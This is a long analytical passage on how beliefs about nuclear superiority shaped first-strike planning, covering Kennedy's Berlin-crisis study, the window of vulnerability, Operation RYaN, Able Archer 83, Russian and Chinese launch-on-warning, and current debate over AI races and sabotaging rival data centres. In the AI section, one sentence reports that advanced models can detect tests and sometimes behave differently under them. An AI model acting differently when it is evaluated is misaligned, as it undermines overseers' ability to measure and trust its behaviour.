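The answer exposed another problem with a small strike, which was that Soviet missiles could be launched before the last American bombs fell. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, quotes the Soviet launch times that General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave Kennedy a week later. A launch would take up to three hours with crews on routine standby, but only five to ten minutes with crews alert and missiles fuelled. Kaysen had allowed 15 minutes between his first and last bombs. He also wanted planners to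 assume that both sides were already on high alert, when Soviet missiles were most likely to be ready.

In October Lemnitzer replied to the criticisms of SIOP-62 by defending it as far better than any earlier plan. He thought it unwise to hold weapons in reserve while so many were vulnerable to attack. He did not object to striking first, which Burr attributes to American plans already including preemption. Burr reads the reply as a tacit rejection of the limited strike, which left Kennedy with no alternative to massive attack.

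Civilians also had doubts. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, and Marcus Raskin of the White House staff criticised the proposal. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, opposed limited nuclear options for defending West Berlin, according to *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*. The need for a plan soon became less urgent, because Khrushchev withdrew his deadline on 17 October. By then he and Kennedy were exchanging private letters.

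Kaysen insisted in 1986 that he had wanted to see what such a plan would look like, not to carry it out, and that he had not been very confident it would work. He acknowledged that making a plan might be a step towards using it. But he thought having only a plan for a huge strike might make one more likely.

Senior officers' hopes are harder to judge. The American Prospect (1994) published notes of a National Security Council meeting on 20 July 1961 and argued that the military had been preparing a preemptive strike since 1957, based on a growing American lead in missiles. It reported that some Air Force and CIA leaders expected the lead to be large enough by late 1963 that a first strike might succeed. The National Security Archive (2014) released excerpts of the report that Kennedy heard that morning, which describe a Soviet surprise attack on the United States. Some other studies by the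 group that wrote the report had the United States launching first. The documents show that officers studied preemption, but the briefing is weak evidence that they were recommending it for 1963.

### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

Four days after Khrushchev dropped his deadline, Kennedy had Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, tell an audience of business leaders how strong the United States was. Gilpatric did not reveal how few ICBMs the Soviet Union had, but he made clear that American intelligence saw through Soviet boasts. He warned that any attack that provoked American retaliation would be "an act of self-destruction". Burr interprets the speech as an attempt to impress on Khrushchev the importance of negotiating.

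Some historians, including Michael Beschloss, have argued that the United States' public dismissal of the Soviet missile lead backfired. Khrushchev had been using the imaginary lead to get concessions, and now everyone knew that the Americans did not believe in it. Soviet leaders could also infer that a country able to count their missiles could probably target them. Their new ICBMs would not be ready in large numbers for another year or more, but they had hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could reach the United States from Cuba. The deployment that Khrushchev ordered in 1962 would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet missiles able to hit American territory.

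The speech was probably only one of several causes. Khrushchev already knew how weak his missile force was, and he did not settle on the Cuban plan until May 1962, seven months after the speech. He also wanted to protect Cuba, which American-backed exiles had invaded at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961.

In *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, Schwarz (2013) puts more weight on American nuclear superiority itself and on the Jupiter missiles that the United States was placing in Turkey and Italy. In February 1961, Senator Albert Gore Sr. called the Jupiters a provocation and wondered how Americans would react if the Soviets put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Schwarz thinks Soviet leaders were right to suspect that Washington found a first strike attractive, and writes that the Kennedy administration "strongly considered" one during the Berlin crisis. Burr writes that Kennedy and his aides "briefly considered"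 a limited strike in case the crisis turned violent. The record of September and October 1961 fits Burr's wording better, because it contains a staff study and a list of questions but no order to prepare the attack.

### Team B and the window of vulnerability

In 1974 Wohlstetter, who had warned in the 1950s that American bombers were vulnerable, accused American intelligence of regularly underestimating Soviet missile forces. He was partly right. A 1979 review found that the agencies had been too slow to foresee improvements in Soviet missile accuracy and the spread of multiple warheads, but had overestimated other things.

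In 1976 the director of central intelligence, George H. W. Bush, allowed outside experts known as Team B to reinterpret the intelligence agencies' evidence. The group that studied Soviet aims, led by the historian Richard Pipes and including Nitze, concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. Some of its reasoning was weak. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union could track submarines without listening for them, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed a system that did so. It also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as it had when that date came.

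Nitze and others warned that a "window of vulnerability" would open in the early 1980s. The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18 missiles that could carry ten warheads each, and the United States had 1,054 missile silos. Two warheads for each silo would require only 211 SS-18s. If each warhead had an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, about 42 silos would survive. The president would still have submarines, but their missiles were then too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos. He might give in rather than attack Soviet cities and lose American cities in return.

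The threat to the silos was more real than the bomber or missile gaps had been, but the Soviet Union still could not have disarmed the United States, because it could not find the submarines that carried about half of America's strategic warheads. The silos may also have been safer than Nitze feared. In 1985 the CIA concluded that the SS-19, one of the two Soviet missiles that most threatened them, was much less accurate than the agency had thought.

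The main American response was the MX, an accurate missile with ten warheads. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 of them among 4,600 shelters so that the Soviet Union would not know which to attack. President Reagan, who had campaigned on the window of vulnerability, cancelled the shelters but kept the missile. Those who warned of this vulnerability wanted new weapons, not an attack on the Soviet Union. But some officials and analysts considered launching the missiles on warning of a Soviet attack, despite the risk of a false alarm.

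In April 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, argued that the government should judge its nuclear forces together instead of asking whether each could survive alone. Soviet submarine missiles could reach American bomber bases in about 15 minutes, while Soviet ICBMs needed about 30 to reach the missile silos. If the Soviets launched both at once, nuclear explosions at the bomber bases would give the president time to fire the American land-based missiles. If they delayed the submarine missiles so that both arrived together, the bombers could take off as soon as American sensors detected the ICBMs.

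The commission still recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, partly to show resolve and to threaten Soviet silos in return. Congress eventually paid for 50, which put 500 accurate warheads in silos the Soviet Union could target. This was bad for crisis stability. The commission also proposed a small missile with a single warhead, which would have been safer, but the government cancelled it after the Cold War.

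### Weapons, alerts and plans to strike

False or exaggerated gaps led American governments to buy weapons and raise alert levels much more readily than to plan an attack. Kaysen's study, by contrast, came after officials had correctly concluded that the United States was ahead. One reason is that the Soviet secrecy that let Americans believe in a missile gap also hid the targets. Satellite photographs then showed how few missiles the Soviet Union had and where some of them stood, which removed a reason to fear it but made a disarming strike easier to imagine.

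The pattern has exceptions. Power thought the Soviet Union might have many hidden missiles, yet he advised striking first if war was inevitable. American bombers were vulnerable, and LeMay's answer was to use them before the Soviets attacked. Planners drew up SIOP-62 while the missile gap was still an election issue, and it included an option for preemption. Fear of a Soviet lead was compatible with plans to strike first, but each plan depended on a belief that war was coming, and none of these officers proposed starting a war simply because the Soviet Union was catching up.

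A real lead only partly explains the Kaysen study. Kaysen was also reacting to a crisis over Berlin and to a war plan that would have killed over 100 million people. The new intelligence made his alternative conceivable, but he might never have written it without the Berlin crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis a year later, the United States had an even larger lead in missiles and faced a more direct confrontation. Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb or invade Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade and a negotiated settlement.

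Four scares in one country are also a small and unusual sample. Eisenhower had good reasons to doubt both the bomber gap and the missile gap, and Reagan in 1983 still had thousands of warheads at sea. Roosevelt may have believed that his enemy was ahead, but he had no nuclear weapons. The American record therefore cannot show what a nuclear-armed government would do if it knew it was behind, as the Soviet government did for most of the 1950s and 1960s.

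## Soviet, Russian and Chinese fears of an American lead

By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had over 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons, and many Americans thought it was pulling ahead. Soviet leaders soon came to fear an American lead instead. The United States had begun a large military build-up, which *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes as largely a reaction to Soviet modernisation. American fear of a Soviet lead thus helped produce the weapons programmes that frightened Soviet leaders.

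A 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study found that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

### Operation RYaN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the main Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, told its officers at a conference that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and might launch a nuclear first strike. He made getting early warning of such an attack the KGB's top priority. The effort became known as Operation RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Andropov became the Soviet leader in November 1982.

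The most detailed American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed American and British officials. The National Security Archive obtained the report in 2015 after a 12-year effort, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, draws on files from the Soviet Union's allies to describe what the agents had to look for:

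| Kind of sign | Examples |
|---|---|
| Political and military | Unusually full car parks at government offices, officials leaving dinners abruptly, faster maintenance of nuclear missiles |
| Intelligence | More Western agents entering Eastern Europe, embassies destroying documents |
| Civil defence | Checks on fallout shelters, large blood drives, museums moving their collections |
| Economic | Large transfers of money to neutral countries, mass slaughter of livestock |

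Most of these signs also appear in peacetime. The list eventually reached 292 signs. If each had a 1 percent chance of appearing by coincidence in any two-week period, an observer would see about three on average and have only a 5 percent chance of seeing none.

From February 1983, KGB officers in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. Those in London did not believe an attack was coming, but they reported anything that matched the list of warning signs. According to the advisory board, they reported a local campaign for blood donors, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. They also sent a British newspaper's story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable, without naming the source. Such reports added to Moscow's worry, which led to more reporting.

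### A Soviet score out of 100

RYaN, or VRYaN, was also the name of a computer model. The advisory board reports that the KGB developed it in the mid-1970s and had it running by 1979. It combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, chosen because Soviet experts thought such factors had decided the Second World War. Some 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour and natural resources. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received monthly results.

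The model gave the United States a fixed value of 100 and scored Soviet strength against it:

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score in 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior; the KGB and the military would warn that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The report also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of its score falling below 40. The board calls such an attack preemptive, but one triggered by a falling score would be preventive. The board found no evidence that the model was tied to military plans or that the Politburo had prepared any plans based on its results.

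Because the American value was fixed, the Soviet score could fall even while the Soviet Union was growing. A Soviet score of 45 would have fallen to 40 if American power had grown by 12.5 percent while Soviet power stood still. If American power had grown 3 percent a year faster than Soviet power, the same fall would have taken about four years.

The score was a poor guide to whether the United States could disarm the Soviet Union. It might fall after a bad harvest that left every missile as safe as before, and it might barely rise if missiles were put on submarines, where they would be harder to destroy. The board cited American simulations suggesting that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their military objectives. That would still have been about 1,500 warheads, enough to destroy every large American city.

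It is also unclear how much of this system worked in 1983. Miles describes RYaN as a research project whose designers were still arguing about which data to use. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East German secret police that "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The board and Miles may be describing different things, the board a working model of the long-term balance and Miles an unfinished system for processing signs of attack. But censors have blacked out much of the board's sourcing, so outsiders cannot check the scores against Soviet records.

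### Which fears were justified

Soviet planners worried about the combined effect of several American advances. Miles describes their fear that accurate new missiles would destroy most Soviet weapons in their silos and that the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile shield President Reagan proposed in March 1983, would stop the rest. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, later told his American counterpart that the threat from SDI was "clear almost to the point of being primitive".

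The Soviets worried most about two missiles, the land-based MX and the submarine-based Trident D-5. Neither was in service in 1983. The first MXs entered their silos in 1986, and the D-5 went to sea in 1990. The missiles already on American submarines were too inaccurate to destroy most silos. The Soviet fear was reasonable as a forecast, but in 1983 the United States could not have carried out the attack they feared.

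SDI was further off. Reagan thought it might take twenty years or more, and the United States never built it. Even a shield that stopped 90 percent of 1,500 surviving warheads would have let 150 through. Soviet planners still had some reason to worry, because even a weak defence can help a country that strikes first, as Kent and Thaler later showed.

The fear for Soviet submarines had the firmest basis. Normally only 15 to 18 percent of them were on patrol or heading there, and the rest were in port, where an attacker could destroy them easily. Moscow also knew from a spy ring in the US Navy that the United States had succeeded in tracking those at sea. Long and Green conclude in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American efforts to track submarines and mobile missiles worked much better than most analysts have recognised.

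The Pershing II, an accurate missile that the United States began to deploy in West Germany in late 1983, threatened the Soviet command system. The advisory board gives its range as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites. Soviet and allied sources credited it with a range of 2,500 kilometres and a warhead that could penetrate the ground to destroy bunkers. They may have exaggerated the range for propaganda, but they also could not easily have verified it. The United States planned to deploy only 108 Pershing IIs, too few to destroy the Soviet arsenal, but the missiles might have killed the few people who could order retaliation.

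Green and Long take these fears more seriously than most scholars do. In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), they use Soviet records and later testimony to argue that Soviet leaders doubted they could preserve mutual assured destruction indefinitely. Long's *Variable MADness* (2025) adds an economic argument. Early in the Cold War the Soviet Union could compete by producing large numbers of weapons. Later the competition depended on quiet submarines, accurate guidance and other technologies in which the Soviet Union lagged, while its economy stagnated. By the mid-1980s the CIA estimated that defence took 16 to 18 percent of Soviet national output, probably at least twice the American share.

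A commenter on Long's essay rejected this conclusion. The commenter accepted that Soviet leaders feared an American attack, but argued that they could easily have kept enough weapons to retaliate. In the commenter's view, the much more expensive aim of matching the United States strained the Soviet economy.

Both views can be partly right. In 1983 the Soviet Union could almost certainly have devastated the United States after an American attack, unless the attack had cut off its command system. Green and Long's evidence is about how long Soviet leaders expected to keep that ability. Their fear of losing it resembles the motive for preventive war, but they responded mainly by protecting their forces. The advisory board expected 75 percent of the Soviet strategic force to be on highly survivable mobile platforms by the late 1990s, up from 25 percent in 1979.

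### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons during an imaginary war. The exercise was annual, but the 1983 version used new message procedures and simulated a move through several stages of alert. Soviet war plans assumed that a real NATO attack might begin under cover of an exercise.

Some accounts hold that the exercise nearly caused a nuclear war. The Nation's *Standing on the Brink* calls the danger the greatest since the Cuban missile crisis. Much of this story comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He recalled that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) concluded that the wider Soviet war scare was genuine, though it relied on Gordievsky's published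 testimony for its account of the Soviet reaction to the exercise.

The advisory board also cited American intelligence that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland had gone on heightened alert. Units stopped routine flights from 4 to 10 November, helicopters carried nuclear weapons to the forces that would use them, and some forces had to be ready around the clock to act within ten minutes. The Soviets also flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years. The board thought that at least some Soviet forces were preparing to preempt a NATO strike or to retaliate. But it admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge", and American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war.

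Miles rejects the idea that the exercise nearly led to war. East German officers knew its script in advance, and a spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. The Soviets monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire. The Politburo's next meeting, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters, though it had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said the exercise never came to its attention. Miles also dates the end of the alert to 9 November, just as the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons. Soviet forces should have been most worried at that point if they had thought the exercise was cover for an attack.

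Miles's evidence makes it unlikely that Soviet leaders considered a first strike that week, but it does not explain every military step. He suggests that the alert was partly a reminder to Washington that Soviet forces were ready. According to the advisory board, however, commanders ordered many of the steps to be kept secret from American intelligence, so those steps could not have been meant as a signal. Local commanders may instead have taken precautions without expecting an attack.

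The archival evidence is inconclusive. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* notes that most of the newly available East German and KGB files on RYaN do not discuss Able Archer. But those files mainly cover the years from 1984 onward, and most KGB records are still closed. Former Soviet officials also had reasons to deny that they had panicked, and Gordievsky had reasons to stress the importance of what he knew.

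Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, may have made the most consequential decision when he saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. An American alert could have looked like the preparation for war that RYaN was meant to detect. The advisory board praised the officers involved but noted that they had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance". Nobody had told them that the Soviet Union might fear an attack.

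### Less time to decide

Soviet fears shortened the time forces needed to launch, even though no leader had decided to attack. Only a very small group, the top political leaders, could release the codes that unlocked Soviet missiles. Blair (2014) argues that neither superpower could safely wait out a nuclear attack, because the first explosions might cut its leaders off from their weapons. Both therefore had a reason to rely on launch on warning.

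The advisory board estimated how much warning Soviet leaders would have:

| Attacking missile | Warning before the early 1980s | Warning by late 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| American ICBM | About 13 minutes | About 30 minutes |
| American submarine missile | About 5 to 15 minutes | Just over 15 minutes, for an attack on Moscow |
| Pershing II | Not yet deployed | About 8 minutes, by Soviet calculations |

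New radars and satellites had just increased Moscow's warning time, and the Pershing II threatened to reverse that gain. Suppose leaders need five minutes to confirm a warning, ten to confer and decide, and three to launch, for a total of 18 minutes. They would have enough time against ICBMs, but against submarine missiles they would have to skip a step. Against the Pershing II, they would not have time to finish conferring.

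Confirmation, which protects against false alarms, is the easiest step to leave out. Suppose satellites produce one false alarm a year and radars would wrongly confirm one in a thousand of them. A government that waits for radar to confirm a satellite warning would get a confirmed false alarm about once in a thousand years. If it acted on satellites alone, it would face a false alarm every year and have to rely on somebody to disbelieve it.

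On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says that he did not inform his superiors. But Miles says that the General Staff accepted his judgment at once, and argues that commanders who truly expected an attack would have challenged it. The alarm came before the first Pershing IIs arrived, when there was still time to look for confirmation.

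Soviet forces were cutting their reaction times. In early 1980 submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order, and by 1985 within 20 minutes. In October 1983 an air force in Poland was given 25 minutes to load one nuclear weapon onto an aircraft and 40 minutes to load two. In 1985 the Soviet Union also completed Perimeter, its backup system for ordering retaliation, which may have reduced the pressure to launch early.

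Faster forces can also make accidents more likely. Maloney (2016) argues that incidents involving Soviet nuclear weapons in the two years after Able Archer may have been more dangerous than the exercise. Some measures were less alarming than they looked. Soviet bombers began patrolling over the Arctic in late 1984, but Podvig (2025) finds no indication that they ever carried nuclear weapons on patrol.

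### Russia after the claim of American primacy

The end of the Cold War widened the American lead. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the United States had used the language of strategic stability in arms talks to shift the nuclear balance in its favor, and the 1991 START treaty reflected the American view of stability more than the Soviet one. Russia then had little money to keep its submarines at sea or maintain its warning radars.

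In 2006 Lieber and Press claimed that an American surprise attack could probably destroy Russia's arsenal. Yegor Gaidar, a former acting prime minister of Russia, wrote in the *Financial Times* that the article had had an explosive effect, and that even moderate Russian commentators took it for official American policy. In Munich in February 2007, President Vladimir Putin warned that missile defences could one day neutralise Russia's nuclear forces and leave the United States free to act as it liked.

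On 1 March 2018 Putin announced several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo. He described them as an answer to the American withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that had limited missile defences. In *Red Glare*, Long (2018) asked why a country with over 1,500 deployed strategic warheads would want such strange weapons, and traced the answer partly to the Second World War, which for the Soviet Union began with a surprise attack. In October 2025 Russia said the nuclear-powered cruise missile had flown 14,000 kilometres.

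These weapons would add little to a first strike. The cruise missile and the torpedo are slow, so they would be poor at destroying American missiles before launch, but they could get around a missile shield to retaliate after an American attack. Russia may also want them for prestige and as bargaining chips. Repairing its warning radars probably did more for its security. By the end of 2017, Russia said that the radars again covered its whole border, closing the gap that Lieber and Press had found.

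Russian doctrine still allows a quick decision to use nuclear weapons. The version Putin approved in November 2024 permits their use after reliable warning of a ballistic missile attack, or of a mass launch of aircraft, drones or cruise missiles that cross the border. It also permits nuclear use in response to attacks on sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. In December 2022 Putin went further, musing that Russia might adopt what he described as the American idea of a disarming strike, but he has not announced such a policy.

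In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed nuclear-capable bombers at several Russian bases, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which suggests that it does not apply these conditions automatically. But the attack came from a country without nuclear weapons and left Russia's missiles and submarines untouched, so it is weak evidence of how Russia would react to an American attack on its deterrent.

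### China's silos and launch on warning

China had more reason than Russia to worry in 2006, when it had only 18 missiles able to reach the United States. It has since built mobile missiles and missile submarines. In 2021 American researchers using satellite images found about 320 new missile silos in three large fields. In its December 2025 report on China's armed forces, the Pentagon estimated that more than 100 of these silos held missiles.

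More silos force an attacker to use more warheads. At two warheads per target, an attacker would have needed 36 warheads for China's 18 missiles but would need 640 for 320 silos, or about 40 percent of the warheads that New START allowed the United States to deploy. If only 100 silos hold missiles and the attacker does not know which, it still has to attack all 320. But if each pair of warheads has a 99 percent chance of destroying a silo, only about one of the 100 missiles would survive on average. The silos protect China much better if it can launch before the warheads arrive.

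China appears to be developing the ability to retaliate on warning of a nuclear attack. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook published in 2013, discussed launching after China had confirmed an enemy nuclear launch but before the warheads landed. The Pentagon calls this "early warning counterstrike". It reported in 2025 that Chinese satellites could detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. That would leave about 25 minutes to respond to an ICBM with a half-hour flight, and much less for a missile from a nearby submarine. Russia has helped China build the warning system.

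Launching on warning is compatible with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first only if the warning is correct, because a launch on a false warning would be a first strike. China used to reduce the risk of such a launch by storing most warheads apart from their missiles, but it cannot do this with missiles meant to launch within minutes.

Chinese officials have long objected to American missile defence. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for use against long-range missiles, and it would probably fire several at each warhead. That is too few to stop 100 missiles, but it might be enough to stop the two or three left after a successful first strike. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly condemned the planned Golden Dome as deeply destabilising.

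An attacker might be able to destroy some of China's nuclear forces with accurate conventional weapons. China would then have to choose between breaking its promise not to use nuclear weapons first and losing part of its deterrent. Some Chinese strategists have questioned whether the promise should apply in that case, but the government repeated it in a November 2025 policy paper on arms control.

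It is hard to say how much of China's build-up comes from fear. China may also want to deter the United States from defending Taiwan, or want an arsenal that fits its status as a great power. A government with any of these aims would build many of the same weapons, so analysts cannot infer the motive from satellite images of silos. China's investment in rapid warning is better evidence of fear, since a country confident that its forces would survive an attack has less need to launch them during one.

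Warning systems can become targets in a conventional war. Acton argues in *Escalation through Entanglement* that the vulnerability of American, Russian and Chinese command systems raises the risk of an unintended nuclear war, including when one country attacks another's early-warning systems or misreads its cyber espionage. In a war over Taiwan, the United States might destroy a Chinese radar to protect its aircraft, and China might think the United States was preparing for a nuclear attack. If China relied mainly on mobile missiles and submarines, it would have more time to check, but only as long as it believed the United States could not find them.

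## Leads in artificial intelligence and the case for attacking a rival's programme

Some strategists now argue that a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) could be worth going to war over. They mostly mean a lead in systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at almost all intellectual work, and superintelligence would far exceed them. A few researchers think AGI has already arrived, but nobody has built a superintelligence. In most versions of the argument, the United States is on course to build such a system first and China has to decide whether to let it, though the roles could be reversed.

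### Why the lead is hard to measure

Satellites can photograph a data centre as easily as a missile silo, but the images don't show what its software can do. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection she wrote with colleagues, points out that progress in AI lies mostly in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Companies do most of the leading work, so a government may be unsure how advanced even its own country's AI is.

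Analysts therefore rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call such assessments imprecise and frequently wrong. A model may score well because its training data contained similar questions. The most advanced models can also often detect tests, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Public benchmarks also do not measure how much a model would help a navy find submarines, which a nuclear rival would badly want to know.

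Outsiders can test only the models that companies release. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model three months after an American company releases one of equal ability. If the American company had held its finished model for five months before release and the Chinese company had held its own for one, the real gap was seven months. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Miles Brundage notes that companies sometimes used to hold a finished model for many months, but that by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. A change in this habit can make a lead appear to grow or shrink when the real gap has not changed.

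A country can also lead in models but trail in chips or electricity. China produces far more electricity than the United States but has fewer of the most advanced chips. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that this shortage could hold China back even if it had the same models as the United States. If one country could run five million copies of the same model and the other one million, the first would have five times as much AI labour.

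Military use of AI may matter more than a lead in the models themselves. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* quotes an analyst who thinks a three-month gap between the best models could soon disappear if the side behind were better at using AI in its operations. The same problem arose with ironclad warships, when France had the ships even though Britain had the materials.

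### From DeepSeek to late 2026

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. Many Americans had expected controls on chip exports to keep China further behind. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". On 27 January Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of its market value.

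Like Sputnik, DeepSeek's R1 was good evidence of technical skill and much weaker evidence of overall strength. The cost that most alarmed investors, about $5.6 million, covered only the final training run of R1's base model, not earlier research and experiments. The length of R1's lag behind OpenAI's o1 was also open to argument, because R1 came four months after the preview of o1 but less than seven weeks after the full version.

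American opinion has moved back and forth since then. In late 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under some conditions. Rendall and his co-authors take this as a sign that Washington was not consistently acting as if it were in a race. In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described Chinese AI as a growing threat to national security. In September President Trump said that the United States was "leading China, and all others".

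By late 2026 the strongest models that anyone could download and run were Chinese and were some months behind the best American models on sale. The leading companies also had better models that they had not released, so public comparisons could not establish the size of the lead. A gap in months is also hard to interpret. If an ability doubles every four months, a three-month lead means about 1.7 times as much of it, and an eight-month lead means four times as much.

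There is less agreement about what China is trying to do. Rendall and his co-authors think it is far from clear that China is racing to build superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race comes almost entirely from people linked to the United States. Some of those people work for technology companies that would gain from lighter regulation, much as the Air Force stood to gain from a missile gap. China could still be hiding a programme, or it could change its mind, and Rendall and his co-authors warn that American talk of a race may persuade it to join one.

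### How a small lead might run away

A lead of a few months would matter more if AI systems did most AI research themselves. Suppose the United States reaches that point three months before China, and its research then runs ten times as fast as before. By the time China reaches the same point, the United States has done work that would have taken thirty months at the old pace. China's research then speeds up as well, so the gap stops growing unless American research is still accelerating.

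Sceptics reply that good ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Thirty months' worth of software progress would not put interceptors into orbit, though it might quickly improve cyberweapons.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from two beliefs held by supporters of a race to superintelligence, that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that the advantage would be decisive only if AI's abilities improved in a leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The system would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. It is doubtful that AI could find every submarine and stop every missile, but a government that believed this was possible would see a rival's project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished.

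Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such an attack. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no need to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size would use a great deal of electricity and employ many people. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Racing also gains the United States little if China can steal the American system by spying, and China has more reason to attack if it cannot.

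This criticism of racing adopts its supporters' assumptions, so it fails as a prediction if those assumptions are wrong. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt one of them, that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others completely.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD). A state that seeks sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it has less reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy, and want to make the arrangement more stable.

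MAIM is only loosely analogous to MAD. Under MAD a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack first, usually without nuclear weapons, to prevent a shift in power. MAIM also depends on AI projects staying easy to wreck, while MAD depends on forces that can survive an attack.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it hold:

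| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70 percent |
| China sabotages or attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | About 60 percent |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60 percent |

Multiplying these estimates gives a chance of about 25 percent that MAIM works as its inventors expect. If each estimate were ten percentage points lower, the result would be 15 percent, and if each were ten points higher, 39 percent. The same estimates give a chance of about 17 percent that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That is the dangerous outcome, although the attack might be only a cyberattack. The estimates are one researcher's judgments about unprecedented events, and they are more useful for locating disagreements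 than for forecasting.

### From a data centre to a nuclear weapon

Several things would have to go wrong before bombing a data centre with conventional weapons led to a nuclear first strike.

The attacker would probably begin with sabotage. Delaney's options range from cyberattacks on training runs, through cutting cables and assassinating researchers, to conventional missiles, tactical nuclear weapons and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. He thinks each is much less likely than the one before it. The victim might never discover a cyberattack, or might be unable to prove who was responsible. States already carry out cyberattacks on one another without going to war, so the crisis could easily end there.

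If sabotage failed, the attacker might consider bombing. Large data centres are fixed, conspicuous and dependent on outside power. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Neither country has nuclear weapons, and the attacks had nothing to do with a race to build AGI. They are evidence that a government already at war will treat data centres as targets, but not that a government would start a war to destroy them.

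Americans have begun to discuss an attack of this kind on China. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes, recommends that the US government rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China, though it does not assume that China will develop AGI first or that the first country to do so would dominate the world. At an online event on 4 September, Stokes included strikes on Chinese data centres among the options that agencies should assess, according to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. He accepted that the strikes could lead to full-scale war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it extremely reckless to risk war between two nuclear powers because a data centre might be used for AGI.

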